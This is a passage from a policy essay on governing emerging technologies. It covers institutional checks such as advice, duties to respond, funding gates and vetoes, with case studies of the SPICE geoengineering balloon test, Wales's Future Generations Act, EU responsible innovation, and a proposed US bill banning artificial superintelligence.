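De Jong places quantum computing at levels 1 to 3 and quantum sensing between the middle and high levels. Most writing on the ethics of quantum computing still focuses on its impacts, which is largely premature on De Jong's account.

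That default is sensible but has exceptions. De Jong notes that a large quantum computer could undermine current security protocols, and people can prepare for this without knowing what else the machine will do. De Jong also accepts that a vast potential impact can justify attention even if it is improbable. AI tutors are another difficult case because a particular tutor may already be on sale, at level 9, while no country has yet replaced most of its teachers. The ministry would need detailed evidence about the software and a close look at who is promoting X and why.

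### Four kinds of power

Officials can ignore these judgements, however good the procedure behind them, unless something obliges them to take notice. Institutions can give such judgements four kinds of force.

| Power | What happens after an unfavourable judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officials may ignore it | Finland's Committee for the Future |
| Duty to respond | Officials must answer, but may refuse to change course | Wales's Future Generations Commissioner |
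| Condition on funding | The project does not get the money | The UK research councils' review of SPICE |
| Veto | The project or law cannot go ahead | No clear case; Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations could delay bills |

Finland's committee has 17 members of parliament and dates from 1993. Once every parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee also studies the effects of new technology. Its members also vote on ordinary laws, so they can use what they learn in other debates. However, ministers do not have to change their budgets because of the committee's views.

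Israel's commissioner had considerably more power, including the power to delay legislation. Two researchers told the Welsh parliament that this power ultimately led to the post being abolished after a single term, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). One case is thin evidence, but the risk is easy to understand, since a parliament can abolish an office it created if that office obstructs its laws.

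How binding a panel's judgements should be depends partly on how reliable they are. Suppose a panel reviews 100 proposals for AI in schools, of which 20 would make schools worse, and correctly judges 80% of both the good and the bad proposals. It would reject 16 bad proposals and 16 good ones, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. Officials could reconsider all 32 if the panel only advised them, but a veto would block the good proposals along with the bad. The veto would be worthwhile only if the harm it prevented was greater than the benefit lost.

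If the panel were right only three times out of five, it would reject 12 bad proposals and 32 good ones. For a veto to be worthwhile, a bad proposal would then have to do almost three times as much harm as a good one does good. Judgements about whole school systems in 2036 are probably less reliable than judgements about a contract for next year, which is a reason to give them less force. A veto makes more sense when the harm would be very large or irreversible.

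### The SPICE stage gate

British research councils made funding for SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) depend on a wider ethical review. The idea was to cool the Earth by putting particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, and the Earth was about half a degree Celsius cooler for around two years after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

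SPICE grew out of a "sandpit" that the research councils held in March 2010, an intensive event where scientists devised new projects with mentors' help. The team would study which particles to use, how to deliver them and what they might do to the climate. To test the delivery system, engineers planned to fly a balloon one kilometre up and pump roughly a bathtub of water up a hose. This would help them design a system 20 kilometres high. The work package that included the test accounted for about £500,000 of a £1.6 million grant. The universities' ethics committees approved the test with little or no comment.

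Richard Owen drew up the criteria for the further review and observed the panel at work. In *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris*, Owen (2014) explains that the councils withheld money for the balloon until the project had passed a stage gate, which companies use to invest in a new product step by step. In June 2011, a panel of two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer and an adviser to an environmental NGO applied five criteria.

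| What the team had to show | Panel's decision |
|---|---|
| The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks | Pass |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Pass |
| The team could explain the project's nature and purpose clearly, and had taken advice on how to do so | Pass, pending more work |
| The team had described possible future uses and their impacts, and would review them as new information emerged | Pass, pending more work |
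| The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses | Pass, pending more work |

The panel advised the councils, which made the final decision. On 26 September 2011, the councils postponed the test so that the team could do more work, especially on consultation. The same day, they received a letter from more than 50 NGOs demanding that they cancel the project. The NGOs called it a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions.

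While working on the remaining criteria, the project's leader learned that one of the sandpit's mentors had applied for a patent on a balloon and hose delivery system shortly before the event. The application named two SPICE scientists as inventors. An internal review found no evidence that anyone had broken the funder's conflict-of-interest rules. But the application made people doubt the motives behind the project, and in May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing the patent and the lack of governance for geoengineering.

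Neither the panel nor the councils vetoed the balloon. The gate delayed it, and during the delay people learned something important that the earlier reviews had not revealed. This is good evidence that a condition on funding can leave decision-makers better informed.

The SPICE case is weaker evidence that the gate could judge desirability. None of the five criteria required the panel to judge whether a world that dimmed the sun would be better than the alternatives. A team with an undesirable goal could have passed by describing the goal carefully and consulting people about it. The councils also told the panel at the outset that it could not discuss whether SPICE should have received funding. Owen considers this a distinct limitation and thinks the councils should have applied the principles of responsible innovation when deciding what research to fund. In *Practising responsibility at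 a UK Funding body*, Macnaghten (2023), who chaired the panel, also stresses timing among the lessons for funders.

Other people did ask about the goal. For *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (2013), Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo interviewed 29 people from NGOs, science and elsewhere, and held a workshop for 15. Nearly everyone agreed that the test posed no direct risk to the environment, but many objected to what it was for. One said, "The purpose was the problem." The researchers had looked for critical but constructive views, so the interviewees were not a representative sample.

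In separate discussion groups, almost all members of the public were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. Macnaghten describes another set of seven groups, in which participants might have accepted the technology if they were confident, for example, that scientists could foresee its side effects and that democracies could control it. Most doubted that these conditions would hold in practice. These findings support de Jong's view that at an early stage, a technology's purpose can matter more than the measurable effects of a test.

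In *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering* (2020), the philosopher Harald Stelzer is less favourable to participation. Stelzer warns that participants may not agree on what the problem is, that the more powerful ones can define it for everyone else, and that some may manipulate the process. Stelzer would rely more on expert assessment that includes ethical analysis and ends in a clear recommendation.

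These are real dangers, but SPICE is a poor example of them. Stelzer writes that increased participation led to the NGOs' petition, but by Owen's account the petition arrived on the day the councils postponed the test to allow more consultation. Experts had already had a chance to assess the test when the universities approved it.

Researchers may also have learned from the gate to be less open. Stilgoe and colleagues compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation at about the same time. E-PEACE was clearly relevant to geoengineering but was not labelled as such, and it avoided some of the attention SPICE attracted. If funders review only projects that state a controversial purpose, applicants have a reason to describe their purpose vaguely.

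### The Welsh duty to future generations

Wales has put a broad description of a good future into law. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 sets seven goals for the country: to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. The Act applies to public policy in general, including technology policy.

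Public bodies must do as much as they can towards these goals, and must meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The Act also sets out five ways of working: thinking long term, preventing problems, involving people, collaborating, and considering how objectives affect one another. It created a Future Generations Commissioner, who mostly advises and encourages. The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20, is to review what a public body is doing. The body must take part and respond to the recommendations, but does not have to carry them out.

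By 2026, only one commissioner, Sophie Howe, had used this power, and only twice. She told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to prompt action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs was not sure that the reviews themselves had changed anything. The economist Calvin Jones pointed out that the commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

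The committee concluded in March 2026 that progress was mixed. In 2025, the Auditor General had found that the Act was changing conversations, long-term planning and some daily decisions, but was not changing the whole system as its authors had intended. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, said that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. The committee also consulted nearly 350 citizens. Few knew much about the Act, but they liked its aims once someone explained them. They often felt that public bodies ignored their views, though they praised work in Swansea and Torfaen as exceptions.

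The parliament's own news release, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (Senedd, 2026), has a harsher title than these findings justify. The Act's first decade included Brexit, a pandemic and a sharp rise in the cost of living, and nobody can observe how Wales would have fared without the Act. The evidence does show that writing goals into law is not enough to achieve them.

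The difficulty arises partly because the goals are broad. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the committee, recalled that the original bill had been about sustainability, "until no one could actually define what they meant by sustainability", according to the Caerphilly Observer. He thought "future generations" might be just as vague. Like the EU treaty goals that von Schomberg relies on, the Welsh goals are unweighted, so they could not settle a choice between X and Y.

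Some witnesses wanted stronger enforcement of the Act, while others feared that sanctions would replace cooperation with mere compliance. As a compromise, the committee recommended letting the commissioner take a public body to court over a decision that went against the Act's principles and goals. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar, had told the committee that some of the Act's duties already seemed suitable for judges to review, but that these duties were procedural. A judge can much more easily establish whether officials considered the long term than whether one future would be better than another.

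### The record of responsible innovation in Europe

In 2011 the European Commission announced that it would reorganise European research around responsible research and innovation as part of Horizon 2020, according to a case study submitted to Britain's national research assessment. Horizon 2020, the EU's main research programme from 2014 to 2020, had a budget of nearly €80 billion. About €462 million of that, or roughly 0.6%, was for its section on science and society, which paid for much of the work on ethics and public engagement.

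The Commission's ambition was larger than that share suggests, because it also wanted responsible innovation to influence projects in the rest of the programme. But Novitzky and colleagues found in a 2020 analysis in Science that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated elements such as ethics, open access and public engagement. Horizon Europe, which succeeded it in 2021, has no separate section of this kind. Responsible innovation produced useful methods, including those of TechEthos, but did not reorganise European research.

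The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took up similar ideas in its 2024 framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies. The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (which includes foresight), public and stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Starting with values is better than treating foresight as a purely technical exercise. However, the framework is advice, and each government still has to decide what its values imply for a particular choice.

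### From plausibility to prohibition

In many scenario exercises, such as Selin and colleagues' genome-editing workshop, participants only have to propose plausible futures. These exercises can still be useful. The education ministry might discover that all three of its futures would require new rules on pupils' data. Participants may also speak more freely if they don't have to defend a preference. But officials may then choose between the futures when they draft the budget, without saying so.

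The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in the United States in September 2026, would instead write a judgement of undesirability into law. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

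*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor AI systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

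People who want the state only to prevent harm could support a ban on systems able to disempower humanity. The definition based on human performance goes further, because it would also ban a system that did exactly what a democratic government wanted. A legislator could still defend it as a precaution, arguing that nobody can reliably tell safe systems of this kind from dangerous ones. Another might think that people should not live alongside such systems even if they were safe, which is a judgement about what kind of future is desirable. The bill's supporters do not have to agree on the reason, but their reasons affect what would justify lifting the ban. Better safety tests might persuade the first legislator but not the second.

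The definition could also cover more than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system would only have to match human performance. A prosecutor might argue that some systems on sale already do. The sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get. With penalties this severe, legislators would need to settle the definition before voting so that companies and their staff would know what they were forbidden to build.

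### Common failures and the cost of preventing them

Participation is token when officials consult people after making the most important decision, as sometimes happens. The SPICE panel could not question the original funding, and many Welsh citizens thought consultations made no difference. To avoid this, the ministry could consult parents before asking companies for bids, tell the parents which decisions are still open, and later publish what it changed as a result and what it refused to change.

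Consulting parents early about AI tutors takes time and money, especially if the ministry pays participants and provides childcare. Parents will also have less definite information, because nobody can show them the product yet. And the ministry has to accept that parents may reject the idea. If it has already decided to buy AI tutors and only wants advice on how to introduce them, it should say so.

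*Capture by sponsors.* People with a stake in the result can influence the choice of scenarios, experts or questions. They can do this without breaking any rules, as the SPICE patent showed. Ministers can also put pressure on a body that depends on them for money. Because of a change in accounting rules, the Welsh commissioner can no longer save up reserves for section 20 reviews and has to rely on funding from the government, which a review may examine. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee suggests that parliament should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner instead.

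Parliamentary funding would reduce the government's control, though a governing party with a large majority might still use its votes to punish a critic. For individual projects, funders can require people to declare patents, shares and consulting work before they help choose what to fund. In a small field, strict rules can exclude the people who understand a technology best, because they often have a financial interest in it. The ministry could let a supplier's engineer answer the panel's questions but not vote on its recommendation. Some experts would probably refuse to take part on those terms.

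A panel can do excellent work and still change nothing, particularly if it reports after the budget. The ministry could link each judgement to a specific decision, such as whether to extend the trial of AI tutors to more districts. It could also promise to reply within three months, with reasons for every recommendation it rejects. Howe wanted Welsh commissioners to have formal power to follow up their reviews and to be able to take public bodies to court if they failed to comply.

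Duties of this kind create paperwork, and officials may come to care more about the reply than about the problem. One Welsh council complained that nearly half of each five-year planning cycle went into preparing the assessment and the plan. A ministry with limited staff should therefore require full replies only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and could publish a short note about the others.

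If nobody revises a judgement, it can outlast the evidence for it. The fourth SPICE criterion dealt with this well by requiring the team to review possible uses and impacts as new information emerged. A ministry could set a date for reconsidering its preference for Y and list events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a large trial in which pupils taught mainly by AI made more friends than those in ordinary classes.

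Frequent revision makes it harder to tell whether a policy is working. The Welsh commissioner opposes continuous changes to the country's progress indicators for this reason. Suppliers and teachers also need some stability, since a college can't recruit staff for a course that may close next year. And each review gives interested companies another chance to lobby.

How a judgement should end depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. Automatic expiry suits a contract for AI tutors, but it would be riskier for a ban on superintelligence, because a deadlocked legislature might let the ban lapse, and people might then build something they could not control. The sponsors' summary mentions no review date for the permanent ban. Legislators could require a review every few years and keep the ban in force unless they voted to lift it. However, a mistaken ban could then last for years, depriving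 people of any medicines or other benefits the forbidden systems would have produced.
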